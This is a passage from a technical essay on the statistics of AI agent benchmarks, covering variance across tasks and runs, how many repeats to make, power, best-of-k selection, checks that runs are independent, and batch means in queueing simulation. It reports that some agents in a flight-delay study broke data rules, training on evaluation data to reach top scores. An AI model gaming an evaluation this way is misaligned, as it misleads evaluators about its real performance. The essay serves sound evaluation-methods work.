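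Mustahsan and colleagues also mistakenly estimate the between-task variance from the observed rates without subtracting $\hat{\sigma}_w^2/T$. Their estimate of $\rho$ for GPT-4o on the hardest level falls from 0.43 with two runs to 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64, and they conclude that complex reasoning tasks need at least 32 runs for a stable estimate. But the missing correction alone would produce values of about 0.48, 0.35 and 0.30, so it accounts for most of the fall. With the correction, an evaluator could use far fewer runs per task, and the precision of $\rho$ would depend mainly on the number of tasks.

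I would also be wary of reading $\rho$ as a measure of an agent's consistency, as Mustahsan and colleagues do. On the hardest GAIA level, $\rho$ rises from 0.304 for GPT-4o to 0.629 for GPT-5, which they take as a gain in consistency. But the within-task variance implied by their figures also rises, from 0.04 to 0.09. GPT-4o's outcomes vary less from run to run because it nearly always fails, and its $\rho$ is low because its success rates also differ little between questions.

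For SWE-bench Verified, the limit follows from figures in the previous section. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of 500 tasks, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. Since $\sigma^2 = \sigma_w^2/N$, the within-task variance is

$$\sigma_w^2 = 500 \times 0.015^2 = 0.1125$$

A single run of a randomly chosen task succeeds with probability 0.344, so the total variance is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.2257. That leaves $\sigma_b^2 = 0.1132$, and the limit is 0.2257/0.1132, or about 2.0. Unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by 29%, as much as doubling the number of tasks would.

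This figure is rough because σ is estimated from only ten scores. At σ = 1.0, the lower end of σ's confidence interval, the limit would be only 1.3. As a check, the agent's pass@5 and pass^5 imply a limit of about 1.7 if its true success rates follow a beta distribution, the flexible curve that Zhou and colleagues fitted to their own data.

The table compares these cases. The within-task variances for GAIA and FRAMES are calculated from the published correlations, and both values for SWE-bench come from the calculation above.

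| Model or agent | Benchmark | Success rate | $\sigma_w^2$ | $\rho$ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | LeetCode | 34.7% | 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | LeetCode | 59.6% | 0.05 | 0.78 | 1.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | LeetCode | 81.2% | 0.06 | 0.59 | 1.71 |
| GPT-5 with search | GAIA, easiest level | 62.3% | 0.05 | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5 with search | FRAMES | 77.3% | 0.09 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
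| GPT-4o with search | GAIA, hardest level | 6.6% | 0.04 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 0.06 | 0.74 | 1.35 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 0.11 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

The limit depends on the agent and the benchmark, so it has to be measured each time. Repeats should help more with agents than with single-turn coding, because an agent makes many decisions in a row, each of which can change what it reads next, and its tools add further variation. In a typical set of five runs, DeepSWE-preview had mixed outcomes on about 37% of tasks, compared with 20% of problems for the average LeetCode model, though the difference in temperature could explain part of this gap. But Devstral-2's limit on the same 500 tasks is 1.35, almost identical to the LeetCode median of 1.34.

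### What a new task costs

If the budget is a fixed number of runs, $B = NT$, the variance becomes $\sigma_b^2/N + \sigma_w^2/B$. The second term doesn't depend on how the runs are divided, and the first is smallest when every run goes to a new task. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues with 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance, the standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks run four times each than with ten tasks run 40 times each.

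So one run per task is best, as long as new tasks are free. On an existing benchmark they nearly are, until the evaluator has used them all. After that, someone has to write a task, build its environment and check its tests. Let $c_p$ be the cost of adding a task and $c_r$ the cost of a run. The budget is then $B = N(c_p + Tc_r)$, and substituting for $N$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{T}\right)(c_p + Tc_r)$$

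Multiplying out leaves one term that grows with $T$, $\sigma_b^2 c_r T$, and one that shrinks, $\sigma_w^2 c_p/T$. The variance is smallest where they are equal:

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_r}}$$

With the median ratio of variances for LeetCode, 0.34, five runs per problem are optimal if a new problem costs about 73 times as much as a run. If it costs 25 times as much, the optimum is about three. For an agent whose two variances are equal, as DeepSWE-preview's roughly are, five runs are optimal at the same 25-fold cost. But an agent run usually costs far more than a single generated solution, which lowers $c_p/c_r$ and therefore the optimal number of runs.

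Zhou and colleagues place the threshold for repeating runs at a cost ratio $c_p/c_r$ of about 3.5, where $T^*$ passes 1. But $T$ must be a whole number, so the real threshold is higher. Comparing the variance at $T = 1$ and $T = 2$ shows that a second run is worthwhile only when $c_p/c_r$ exceeds $2\sigma_b^2/\sigma_w^2$, which is twice their figure.

Getting $T$ slightly wrong widens the interval only a little. With five runs, the interval is 1.3% wider than it could have been if the true optimum is 16 runs, and 9% wider if the optimum is 1.6.

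On the LeetCode benchmark, estimating $\sigma_w^2$ is a better reason to repeat runs than improving precision. We can't estimate it from a single run per task, and without it we can't calculate the limit or an interval for the fixed set of tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per task, with most of the remaining budget going to new tasks. The pilot estimates the limit only roughly. With two runs of all 99 problems, the 95% interval for a model's limit had a median width of 0.54, and five runs reduced that to 0.33. That is enough to distinguish a limit of 1.1 from one of 2, but not 1.3 from 1.5.

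### Variants, scenarios and scaffolds

The same algebra applies wherever observations come in groups. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used it to test whether coding agents still fix a bug after someone rewrites the surrounding code without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables or swapping the branches of a condition. On each of 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, an agent made 20 runs on the original code and one run on each of 20 rewritten variants.

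For a single task, the variants now play the part that tasks played above. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the agent's true success rate across variants and $\nu$ the average variance within them. With $R$ runs in total and $K$ runs per variant, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R}$$

which rises with $K$, so one run per new variant is the best allocation. Suppose the success rate averages 50% and $\sigma^2$ is 0.05, which makes $\nu$ 0.20. Twenty variants with one run each have a standard error of 11 points, while four variants with five runs each have one of 15.

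The proof counts only the cost of runs, which suits this experiment because a program generates the variants for almost nothing. It wouldn't suit tasks that people write by hand. A failure on one variant may also be due to the rewrite or to chance, and one run isn't enough to tell which. The averages were still precise enough to be useful. The rewrites lowered success by up to 6.7 points, and the drop was significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. For an individual task, 20 runs on each side could detect only differences of about 25 points or more.

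Tasks often come in groups, too. Milletarì and Kundu compared an open model, Qwen-3.8-27B, before and after further training on Thinkingbox, a benchmark with five business scenarios of about 100 tasks each. The success rate rose by 14.5 points in banking support, by about 9 in each of booking, car insurance and consulting, and by 3.9 in retail, for an average gain of 9.0 points. If the claim is only about tasks in those scenarios, combining the published errors gives a standard error of 0.5 points for the average. For a claim about business scenarios in general, the five gains are the observations, and their spread gives a standard error of 1.7 points, which adding tasks to each scenario would barely reduce.

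Scaffolds can set a similar floor. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nearly 30,000 runs from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, along with a smaller second collection. They calculated how reliably each benchmark ranks the underlying models, where reliability is the share of the variance in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between models. With $N$ tasks and $S$ scaffolds, it is

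$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{N} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{S} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{NS}}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of the lasting differences, $\sigma_{MT}^2$ reflects models that do unusually well on particular tasks, and $\sigma_{MS}^2$ reflects models that suit particular scaffolds. The last term, $\sigma_e^2$, includes run-to-run variation, which the researchers could not isolate because the leaderboard rarely repeats a run.

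Even infinitely many extra tasks would raise a benchmark's reliability by at most 0.097, because the term $\sigma_{MS}^2/S$ does not shrink as $N$ grows, and each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 web-browsing tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same total number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, because models that happen to suit one benchmark lose that advantage in the average.

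The leaderboard can still be useful for someone choosing a complete agent. When Hardy and colleagues ranked fixed pairs of model and scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994, because the scaffold is then part of what the evaluator wants to measure. The estimates for models alone are uncertain, because two or three scaffolds are too few to show reliably how much scaffolds vary. On Online-Mind2Web, the expected agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of models was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58.

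## One machine-learning task, 52 runs per agent

A team that wants an agent for one job of its own has only one task to measure. On SWE-bench Verified, random variation on individual tasks largely cancelled out across the 500 tasks. With one task there is no such averaging, so the run-to-run standard deviation is the within-task standard deviation. But the standard error of a claim about this task alone has no between-task term, so more runs can make it as small as the budget allows.

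*Identical Runs, Different Results*, by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, studies one machine-learning task. The agent receives a working program that trains a statistical model to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, using eight fields such as carrier, route and departure time. It can edit the training code and run up to 40 experiments. The researchers then score its final code on one million flights that no agent has seen. The score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the starting code gives 0.7148.

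The researchers paired three agents with two open-weight models and ran each pairing 52 times with the same data, prompt and computing budget. In ten of the 312 runs, the agent broke the task's data rules, and only the last column of the table includes those runs.

| Agent | Model | Compliant runs | Mean AUC | Standard deviation | Mean of all 52 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi | GLM-5.3 Flash | 52 | 0.7361 | 0.0104 | 0.7361 |
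| Hermes | GLM-5.3 Flash | 47 | 0.7379 | 0.0112 | 0.7427 |
| OpenCode | GLM-5.3 Flash | 51 | 0.7400 | 0.0097 | 0.7417 |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 52 | 0.7403 | 0.0096 | 0.7403 |
| Hermes | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 49 | 0.7441 | 0.0109 | 0.7459 |
| pi | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 51 | 0.7456 | 0.0125 | 0.7455 |

Every compliant run improved on the starting code, by about 0.026 on average, so a few runs are enough to show that these agents help. Telling the agents apart is much harder, because their six means differ by at most 0.0095, which is less than the median run-to-run standard deviation of 0.0107.

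Suppose a team runs pi and OpenCode three times each on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. The true gap, as far as 52 runs can show, is 0.0053, and the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0125^2 + 0.0096^2}{3}} = 0.0091$$

The gap is only 0.58 standard errors, so OpenCode, the weaker agent here, comes out ahead about 28% of the time. For pi and Hermes on the same model, the gap is 0.0015 and the weaker agent wins 44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared every possible draw of three runs for pairs of agents that share a model and found the same range, 28% to 44%.

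The power formula used for SWE-bench gives about 66 runs of each agent to detect the 0.0053 gap, 113 for the widest gap on GLM-5.3 Flash, and 39 for the widest on GLM-5.3, a larger model that the researchers tested afterwards. These estimates are biased low, because the researchers picked the widest gaps after seeing the data. Detecting the 0.0015 gap between pi and Hermes would take about 800 runs of each. It makes more sense to decide in advance what difference would change the choice of agent, and to plan enough runs to detect it.

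The cost is sometimes modest. At list prices, 113 runs each of pi and OpenCode on GLM-5.3 Flash would cost about $120, but 39 runs each of pi and Hermes on GLM-5.3 would cost about $750.

Even with a single task, the evaluator has to decide what the score should estimate. The million test flights came from 2006, as did the data the agents used to check their work. On a million flights from 2007, the delivered programs kept only a third of their improvement. The gap between the highest and lowest of the six pairings' means fell to 0.0021, and the median standard deviation fell to 0.0060. Detecting that gap would take about 130 runs per pairing, compared with 20 on the 2006 flights.

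### Choosing a result and ranking agents

A team that wants one good prediction model rather than a ranking of agents needs far fewer runs. It can run an agent three times, reject any run that broke the rules, and keep the program that scores best on the evaluation set. This set contains 100,000 labelled flights, which the agent can also use to check its work. For a typical pairing, three attempts raised the median AUC on the unseen 2006 flights by 0.0081 compared with a single attempt (95% interval 0.0063 to 0.0098), and ten attempts raised it by 0.0136.

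If $F(x)$ is the probability that one run scores at most $x$, the best of $k$ runs scores at most $x$ with probability $F(x)^k$. The median of the best score is therefore the point where

$$F(x) = 0.5^{1/k}$$

The median best score from three runs is at the 79th percentile of single runs, and from ten runs it is at the 93rd. On a bell curve, the 79th percentile is 0.82 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.0107, that predicts a gain of 0.0088, close to the measured 0.0081. Run-to-run variation makes several attempts worthwhile, though it also obscures the ranking. Much of the benefit is protection against a bad run. Between one attempt and ten, the 5th percentile of the chosen program's score rose by 0.0240, while the 95th rose by only 0.0076.

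Three runs are enough to pick out the best of the three programs because a single score measures each delivered program almost exactly. Within a pairing, scores on the evaluation set put the programs in nearly the same order as scores on the unseen 2006 flights (a rank correlation of 0.99). Ranking the agents requires comparing their averages, and with three runs each average has a standard error of about 0.006, which is larger than any gap in the table between agents on the same model.

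Selection also fails when one score is weak evidence of a candidate's quality. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied methods that improve an agent by repeatedly rewriting its instructions, memories or scaffold and keeping the changes that score higher. One experiment used 100 candidate sets of written instructions, called skills, for Terminal-Bench tasks. A skill's quality is the agent's average success rate when using it, which a single run measures poorly. A selection rule based on one run per skill picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, no better than chance.

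Repeating such choices produces scores that overstate the agent's performance. When Zeng and colleagues followed two of these methods, the scores used for selection rose by 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points, but fresh runs of the selected versions showed changes of between +0.4 and −3.2 points. The methods had mostly selected lucky scores. A team choosing between three programs therefore needs to know how precisely it can score one of them before trusting the winner.

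### Rule-breaking runs at the top

The task rules forbid training on the evaluation flights or computing features from the batch of flights that the model is scoring. Five runs trained on the evaluation flights and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. Another five computed features from the batch and scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036. The best compliant run scored 0.7695, and the seven highest scores in the study all came from runs that broke a rule. None of the ten had access to the held-out flights, and training on extra data from the same year may really have improved some of the models.

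The runs that broke the rules affect the maximum most. Without them, the best score falls from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Including them changes the spread between the six means only from 0.0095 to 0.0098, but it still reorders agents whose means are close. Hermes on GLM-5.3 Flash broke the rules in 5 of 52 runs, and those five scored about 0.05 higher on average than its other runs. Including them raises its mean from 0.7379 to 0.7427, which moves Hermes from second to first among the three agents on that model.

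They also raise the median standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133, so including them in a power calculation would increase the required number of runs by about 55%.

Choosing by score makes the problem worse, and more attempts increase the risk. Four of the 52 Hermes runs on GLM-5.3 Flash trained on the evaluation flights, and each outscored every compliant run in the study. The probability that at least one such run is among $k$ attempts is

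$$1 - \left(\frac{48}{52}\right)^k$$

or 21% for three attempts and 55% for ten. A team that keeps the highest score without checking the code would then end up with a forbidden program. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend rejecting such runs before comparing scores. They searched every delivered program for the two violations and read each match, though a violation of some other kind could have escaped them. Dropping the runs also changes the target quantity to the average score of compliant runs, so the evaluator should report the share of violations next to it.

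### Running the agent again or scoring its output again

Estimating how much an agent's results vary requires running the agent again from a fresh start, because rescoring an existing output repeats only the measurement. In the flight-delay study, retraining and rescoring a program the agent had delivered changed its AUC by about 0.0002, while the AUC across separate agent runs had a standard deviation of 0.0107. Scoring one program 52 times would therefore give a tiny standard deviation that doesn't show how much the agent's next attempt could differ.

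In other evaluations the measurement contributes much more of the variance. Each method that Zeng and colleagues studied produces a rewritten agent, whose score varies between attempts at the benchmark. They ran each method $R$ times, usually eight, and put each resulting agent through the benchmark $M$ times. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the true scores of the agents that one method produces, and $\sigma^2$ the average variance of an agent's score when it repeats the benchmark. Both can be estimated with the two-level estimator used earlier for tasks and runs, with agents in place of tasks and benchmark scores in place of single outcomes. The estimate of $\tau^2$ can be negative, as it was in 9 of 117 configurations, and the researchers then report $\tau$ as zero.

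The variance of the average score over $N$ runs of the method, $(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/M)/N$, also has the same form as before, so evaluating the same agents more times shrinks only the $\sigma^2$ part. How much this helps varies widely between methods. For GPT-5.6 Luna on Terminal-Bench, the method GEPA had a $\tau$ of 6.0 points and a $\sigma$ of 3.6. If the rival method varied as much, detecting a lead of 3.4 points, the median claimed in nine papers on such methods, would take 67 runs of each method with one evaluation per run, or 52 with eight evaluations per run. For another method, Trace2Skill, $\tau$ was 0 and $\sigma$ was 4.0, so eight evaluations per run would cut the requirement from 22 runs to 3.

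The requirement of 3 is optimistic. With only eight runs of the method, an estimated $\tau$ of zero is compatible with a true value of up to about 2.5 points, which would raise the requirement to 12.

When a language model acts as judge, an evaluator can also have it grade the same transcript again. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this for a benchmark of 258 scenarios in which an agent has to read images and act on them with software tools. They separately repeated complete runs of the agent. The standard deviation was below 1.3 points in both cases.

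This is a good design because the variance of the complete runs includes both the agent's and the judge's, so subtracting the judge's variance leaves the agent's. But if we know only that both standard deviations are below 1.3 points, we can't tell whether the judge contributes nearly all of the variance or hardly any.

Three repeats, a common choice in agent evaluations, give only an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate, so an estimate of 1.3 points would be compatible with anything from 0.7 to 8.2 points. By Wang's rule of thumb for within-task variance, an agent that passes 40% of 258 scenarios should have a run-to-run standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Three repeats of such an agent would still give an estimate below 1.3 points about 30% of the time.

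A consistent judge can still make systematic errors. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the judge passed 34 of 100 sampled transcripts, while the majority of three human experts passed 44. Having the judge grade the transcripts again would not remove that difference.

### Checking that the repeats are independent

In the flight-delay study, each run had its own container, an isolated software environment, and nothing carried over from one run to the next. But the models ran on hosted services, whose operators can change the software, the load or the routing at any time. Several other things can link runs that look separate:

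- A service may return a stored response to a repeated request, so that two runs share one random draw. (Prompt caching is different. It reuses computation on the input, and the model still samples a new output.)
- Runs on one machine may compete for memory or processor time, or find files that an earlier run left behind.
- An update to a hosted model shifts every run after it.

A shared shift does the most damage when it coincides with one arm of a comparison. Suppose each day moves all of that day's scores up or down by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.003. If a team runs pi 52 times on Monday and OpenCode 52 times on Tuesday, the standard error of the difference is

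$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{0.0107^2}{52} + 0.003^2\right)} = 0.0047$$

instead of 0.0021. The spread within each arm gives no warning, because all the runs in an arm move together.

Running both agents equally often on each day solves this, because the day's shift then cancels out of the difference between them, as shared task difficulty does in a paired comparison. Spreading runs over more days also gives a more precise estimate of one agent's absolute score. With four runs on each of 13 days, the standard error of the mean would be 0.0017, compared with 0.0033 for 52 runs on one day.

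Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had every machine run every pairing, so a slow machine could not favour one pairing. They ran the larger model, GLM-5.3, a day after GLM-5.3 Flash, and it scored 0.0091 higher, or 7.1 standard errors. That standard error does not account for any change in the service between the two arms. If the service had shifted all scores in each arm by a separate random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.003, the same gain would be about 2 standard errors.

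The researchers checked for drift by comparing the first and second halves of the GLM-5.3 runs, whose averages agreed to four decimal places. With about 72 compliant runs in each half, this check could reliably detect only a drift of about 0.005 or more, which is over half the gain, and it couldn't detect a change that happened before the first GLM-5.3 run. A small earlier study gives better evidence because its runs of both models overlapped in time on the same day. The larger model led by 0.0075, but this was only 1.7 standard errors, with eight runs of one model and nine of the other. The researchers consider a change at the service an unlikely explanation but don't rule it out. Alternating between the two models would have settled the question without adding runs.

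Zhou and colleagues tested for order effects in their LeetCode data. They had sent the five runs of each problem as separate requests in one batch, numbered 1 to 5. They compared success rates by number to see whether the service treated some positions differently. The largest gap was 0.8 points under the detailed prompt and 1.4 under the short one, both consistent with chance. They also checked whether runs with neighbouring numbers agreed unusually often on problems with both successes and failures. Neighbouring runs agreed 49.7% of the time and other pairs 51.9%. The difference is small, and dependence would usually make neighbouring runs agree more often than other pairs.

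Neither test can detect drift over the hours that a batch takes, because the run numbers are only labels and the order in which the service processed the requests is unknown. Both tests would also miss a stored response returned all five times. Every run number would have the same success rate, and the second test would exclude the problem because its outcomes never differ. The repeated response would also make the within-task variance look smaller than it is, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that repeats are unnecessary.

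Zhou and colleagues advise evaluators to timestamp requests or interleave them. Timestamps let an evaluator plot scores against time and, if the runs cover more than two or three days, use the two-level estimator above with days in place of agents. Stored responses are easier to find by comparing transcripts. Agent runs usually diverge within their first hundred tokens, so two long runs that match word for word almost certainly came from the same draw.

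## A simulated queue: one long run or many short ones

When a single run takes hours or days, an evaluator may not have time for 52 separate runs. A faster alternative is to make one long run, cut it into segments and treat each segment as a separate observation. Researchers who simulate queues have studied the choice between these methods for decades. Segmenting often works in their field, and they know exactly which conditions it requires.

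A researcher simulates a counter with one server, where customers arrive at random intervals and each takes a random amount of time to serve. The researcher wants to estimate the long-run average wait, which is the value the average approaches as the simulation continues indefinitely. In one design, called independent replications, the researcher runs the simulation many times, starting each run with an empty counter and simulating a fixed number of customers, then averages the results. In the other design, the researcher simulates the same total number of customers in a single run.

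The trouble with the single run is that each wait depends on the one before. If customer $i$ waits $W_i$ and then takes $S_i$ to serve, and the next customer arrives $A_i$ after customer $i$ did, the next wait is

$$W_{i+1} = \max(0,\; W_i + S_i - A_i)$$

When the line is long, many customers in a row wait a long time. This is autocorrelation, the correlation between observations at different times in the same run.

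### What a correlated step is worth

A simpler series shows the effect exactly. In a first-order autoregressive series, each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise:

$$X_t = 0.9\,X_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Let the long-run mean be 0 and scale the noise so that $X_t$ has variance 1. Values $k$ steps apart then have correlation $0.9^k$, which is 0.35 after 10 steps and 0.00003 after 100. Adding up the correlations between all pairs of steps gives the variance of the average over $n$ steps:

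$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 0.9^k\right) = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+0.9}{1-0.9} = \frac{19}{n}$$

Nineteen correlated steps give as much information about the mean as one independent observation. A run of 10,000 steps therefore has an effective sample size of 10,000/19, or about 526, and a standard error of 0.044. A researcher who treated the steps as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.010, and the resulting 95% interval would contain the true mean only about 35% of the time.

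Busier queues need much longer runs. At a counter where the gaps between arrivals and the service times are both exponentially distributed, estimating the average number of customers present takes $2(1+u)/(1-u)^2$ average service times per independent observation, where $u$ is the load, the fraction of time the server is busy. That is 90 service times at a load of 80% and 380 at 90%. Whitt's *Planning Queueing Simulations* (1989) provides simple formulas for the run length needed to reach a desired precision, which researchers can use before they have any data.

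### Cutting the run into batches

The method of batch means estimates the standard error from the run itself. Haas (2020), in *Steady-State Simulation*, sets out the core of the recipe, to which researchers usually add a step at each end:

1. Discard the start of the run, while the process still depends on its starting state.
2. Cut the rest into $b$ batches of $m$ consecutive steps.
3. Average the steps in each batch.
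4. Compute the variance $s^2$ of the $b$ batch averages, dividing by $b-1$. The standard error of the overall average is $s/\sqrt{b}$.
5. Check the correlation between neighbouring batch averages. If it is clearly above zero, use longer batches and repeat.

The 95% interval is the overall average plus or minus $t \cdot s/\sqrt{b}$. The multiplier $t$ allows for the imprecision of $s$ and equals 2.26 for 10 batches and 2.05 for 30.

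Long batches work because only the steps near a cut have much correlation with the neighbouring batch. Lengthening the batches adds steps in the middle, while the stretch near each cut stays the same. For the autoregressive series, the variance of a batch average is

$$v_m = \frac{1}{m}\left[19 - \frac{180\,(1-0.9^m)}{m}\right]$$

Splitting a run of 10,000 steps into batches of 10 gives 1,000 batches, and $v_{10}$ is 0.728. Dividing $v_{10}$ by 1,000 gives an estimated variance of 0.00073 for the overall average, which is 38% of the true value, 0.0019. The table gives the same calculation for other batch lengths.

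| Steps per batch | Batches | Correlation of neighbouring batch averages | Expected variance estimate, share of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.90 | 5% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.52 | 38% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.05 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.005 | 99% |

Longer batches reduce the bias of the estimated standard error but leave fewer batches to estimate it from. With ten batches, the estimate has a relative error of about 24%, the same as when estimating σ from ten benchmark scores. With 100 batches, the relative error is 7% and the bias is only about 5%, so 100 steps per batch is a reasonable choice here.

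The correlation check can miss a small correlation, because chance alone gives 100 independent batch averages an estimated correlation of about ±0.1, enough to hide the true 0.05. With ten batches the chance error is about ±0.3, so the check is nearly useless. Another useful check is to calculate the standard error at several batch lengths and see whether it levels off. Geyer (1992), in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, recommends at most 10 to 30 batches and prefers to estimate the autocorrelations directly when little is known about the process. He tested batch means on an autoregressive series with correlation 0.98, where 10,000 steps estimate the mean only about as precisely as 100 independent observations. In 200 simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true mean 91% of the time with 10 batches and 87.5% with 30.

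Thinning a run, which means keeping only widely spaced steps, reduces the correlation between values but also discards information. Keeping every 50th step of the autoregressive series leaves 200 almost independent values, while the full run was equivalent to 526 independent ones. Geyer proves that, for a broad class of processes, thinning always loses precision if using the extra values takes no extra computation.

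In some queues, when a customer arrives at an empty counter, nothing that happened earlier affects what follows, so the stretches between such arrivals are exactly independent. The long-run average wait is the average total wait per stretch divided by the average number of customers per stretch. Haas calls this the regenerative method and notes that it doesn't require discarding the start of the run. Batch means are for processes where the researcher can't find such restart points.

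### The price of starting again

Independent replications avoid correlated batches, but each one restarts the process and so adds starting bias. This is the error in an average that arises because the early part of a run differs from the rest. For example, when a counter opens empty, the first customers have unusually short waits.

Suppose the autoregressive series always starts two standard deviations below its mean. After $t$ steps its expected value is $-2 \times 0.9^t$, and these shortfalls add up to 18 over a run. In one run of 10,000 steps, the bias of the average is −18/10,000, or −0.0018. In a run of 100 steps it is −0.18. Averaging 100 such runs doesn't reduce this bias, because every run has the same bias.

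The next table compares designs that each simulate 10,000 steps. Total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error.

| Design | Steps used | Bias | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 10,000 | 10,000 | −0.002 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 10 runs of 1,000 | 10,000 | −0.018 | 0.043 | 0.047 |
| 100 runs of 100 | 10,000 | −0.180 | 0.040 | 0.184 |
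| 100 runs of 100, first 30 steps discarded | 7,000 | −0.011 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| 100 runs of 100, first 50 steps discarded | 5,000 | −0.002 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

With 100 short runs and nothing discarded, the bias is more than four standard errors, and the 95% interval contains the true mean less than 1% of the time. A shift shared by all the runs doesn't change the spread among their averages, so the spread can't reveal this bias. Discarding the first 50 steps of each short run reduces the bias to that of the long run but removes half the data, while discarding 50 steps from the long run would remove only half a percent.

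Discarding 30 steps is close to the best compromise for the short runs. Kelton and Law (1984), in *An Analytical Evaluation of Alternative Strategies in Steady-State Simulation*, analysed this trade-off for an autoregressive series with high autocorrelation. They concluded, contrary to several earlier studies, that discarding some early output can be an effective and efficient remedy.

Ten runs of 1,000 steps do nearly as well as one run of 10,000, which agrees with the theory. In *The Efficiency of One Long Run Versus Independent Replications in Steady-State Simulation*, Whitt (1991) found general support for one long run. But for the queueing models he examined, which started empty, a moderate number of replications was essentially as efficient, and he ruled out only large numbers of very short runs.

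How slowly the starting effect fades also matters. *To Batch or Not to Batch* (Alexopoulos and Goldsman, 2003) added a starting effect of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ to the autoregressive series with correlation 0.9. It compared 20 separate runs of $m$ steps with one run cut into 20 batches of $m$ steps, repeating each experiment 10,000 times. With $m = 100$, the 95% intervals contained the true mean 52% of the time for separate runs and 91% for batches. With $m = 2,500$, the figures were 51% and 93%, so making the separate runs 25 times longer did not improve their coverage.

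The reason is that the bias and the standard error shrink at the same rate. Over a run of $m$ steps, the starting effect averages about $2/\sqrt{m}$, while the standard error for 20 runs is $\sqrt{19/(20m)}$. Their ratio is

$$\frac{2/\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{19/(20m)}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{20}{19}} \approx 2.05$$

for any $m$. For the single run of $20m$ steps, the ratio is $2/\sqrt{19}$, or 0.46. When the effect faded faster, as $1/t$, both designs reached about 95% once $m$ was 1,000. With no starting effect, separate runs have the advantage, because their averages are truly independent and batch averages only approximately so.

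With a good starting state, several short runs can be more accurate than one long run. Grassmann (2015), in *Using Multiple Runs in the Simulation of Stochastic Systems*, calculated the error in the average number of customers at a counter with a load of 80%, for a total simulated time of 1,000 average service times. The mean squared error, which is the square of the total error above, was 1.57 for one run and 1.02 for six runs that each started empty. Discarding early output made the single-run estimate worse.

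Empty is the most probable state in this model, so each fresh start adds some correct information. The result also depends on the small amount of data. Each independent observation takes 90 service times, so the whole simulation provides only about 11, and the random error is large enough to justify accepting some bias to reduce it. The bias, calculated with the standard formula for this queue, is roughly −0.6 customers for six runs and −0.1 for one, when the true average is 4. Grassmann warns that if the starting state is very close to the long-run average, the best design by this criterion is a huge number of tiny runs, which return the researcher's initial guess.

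### When batches can stand in for runs

Batch means give a valid standard error under four conditions, which a simulated business run by an AI agent can easily break:

- The process has a stable long-run distribution. If customers arrive faster than the server can serve them, the line grows forever and there is no long-run average wait to estimate.
- Its correlation dies out fast enough. If correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite, neighbouring batches remain correlated however long they are.
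- The batches are much longer than the correlation lasts. In the autoregressive series, the variance estimate falls short by about $9.5/m$, so batches of 100 steps lose about 10% and batches of 1,000 about 1%.
- The run visits every kind of behaviour that contributes to the long-run average, and does so often enough to show how common each kind is.

Haas adds that a long-run average is the right target only when the system has no natural starting state or end and settles quickly. A bank that opens empty at nine and closes at five has both. If the manager wants the average wait over a working day, the early period counts toward that average, and the researcher should simulate many separate days.

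The last of the four conditions is the hardest to check from a single run. Suppose the server has a fast mode and a slow mode, spends half its time in each in the long run, and switches on average once every 100,000 customers. The average wait is 2 minutes in the fast mode and 10 in the slow one, so the long-run average is 6. About 90% of runs of 10,000 customers stay in one mode throughout. In such a run, the batch averages are all near 2 or all near 10 and the correlation between them is negligible, so the interval is narrow and excludes 6.

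Simulation researchers call such a process nearly decomposable, because its states fall into groups with rare moves between them. Several runs can expose the problem, but only if they start differently. If each of four runs starts in a randomly chosen mode, there is an 87.5% chance that both modes appear at the start. If all four start in the fast mode, there is a 67% chance that none leaves it.

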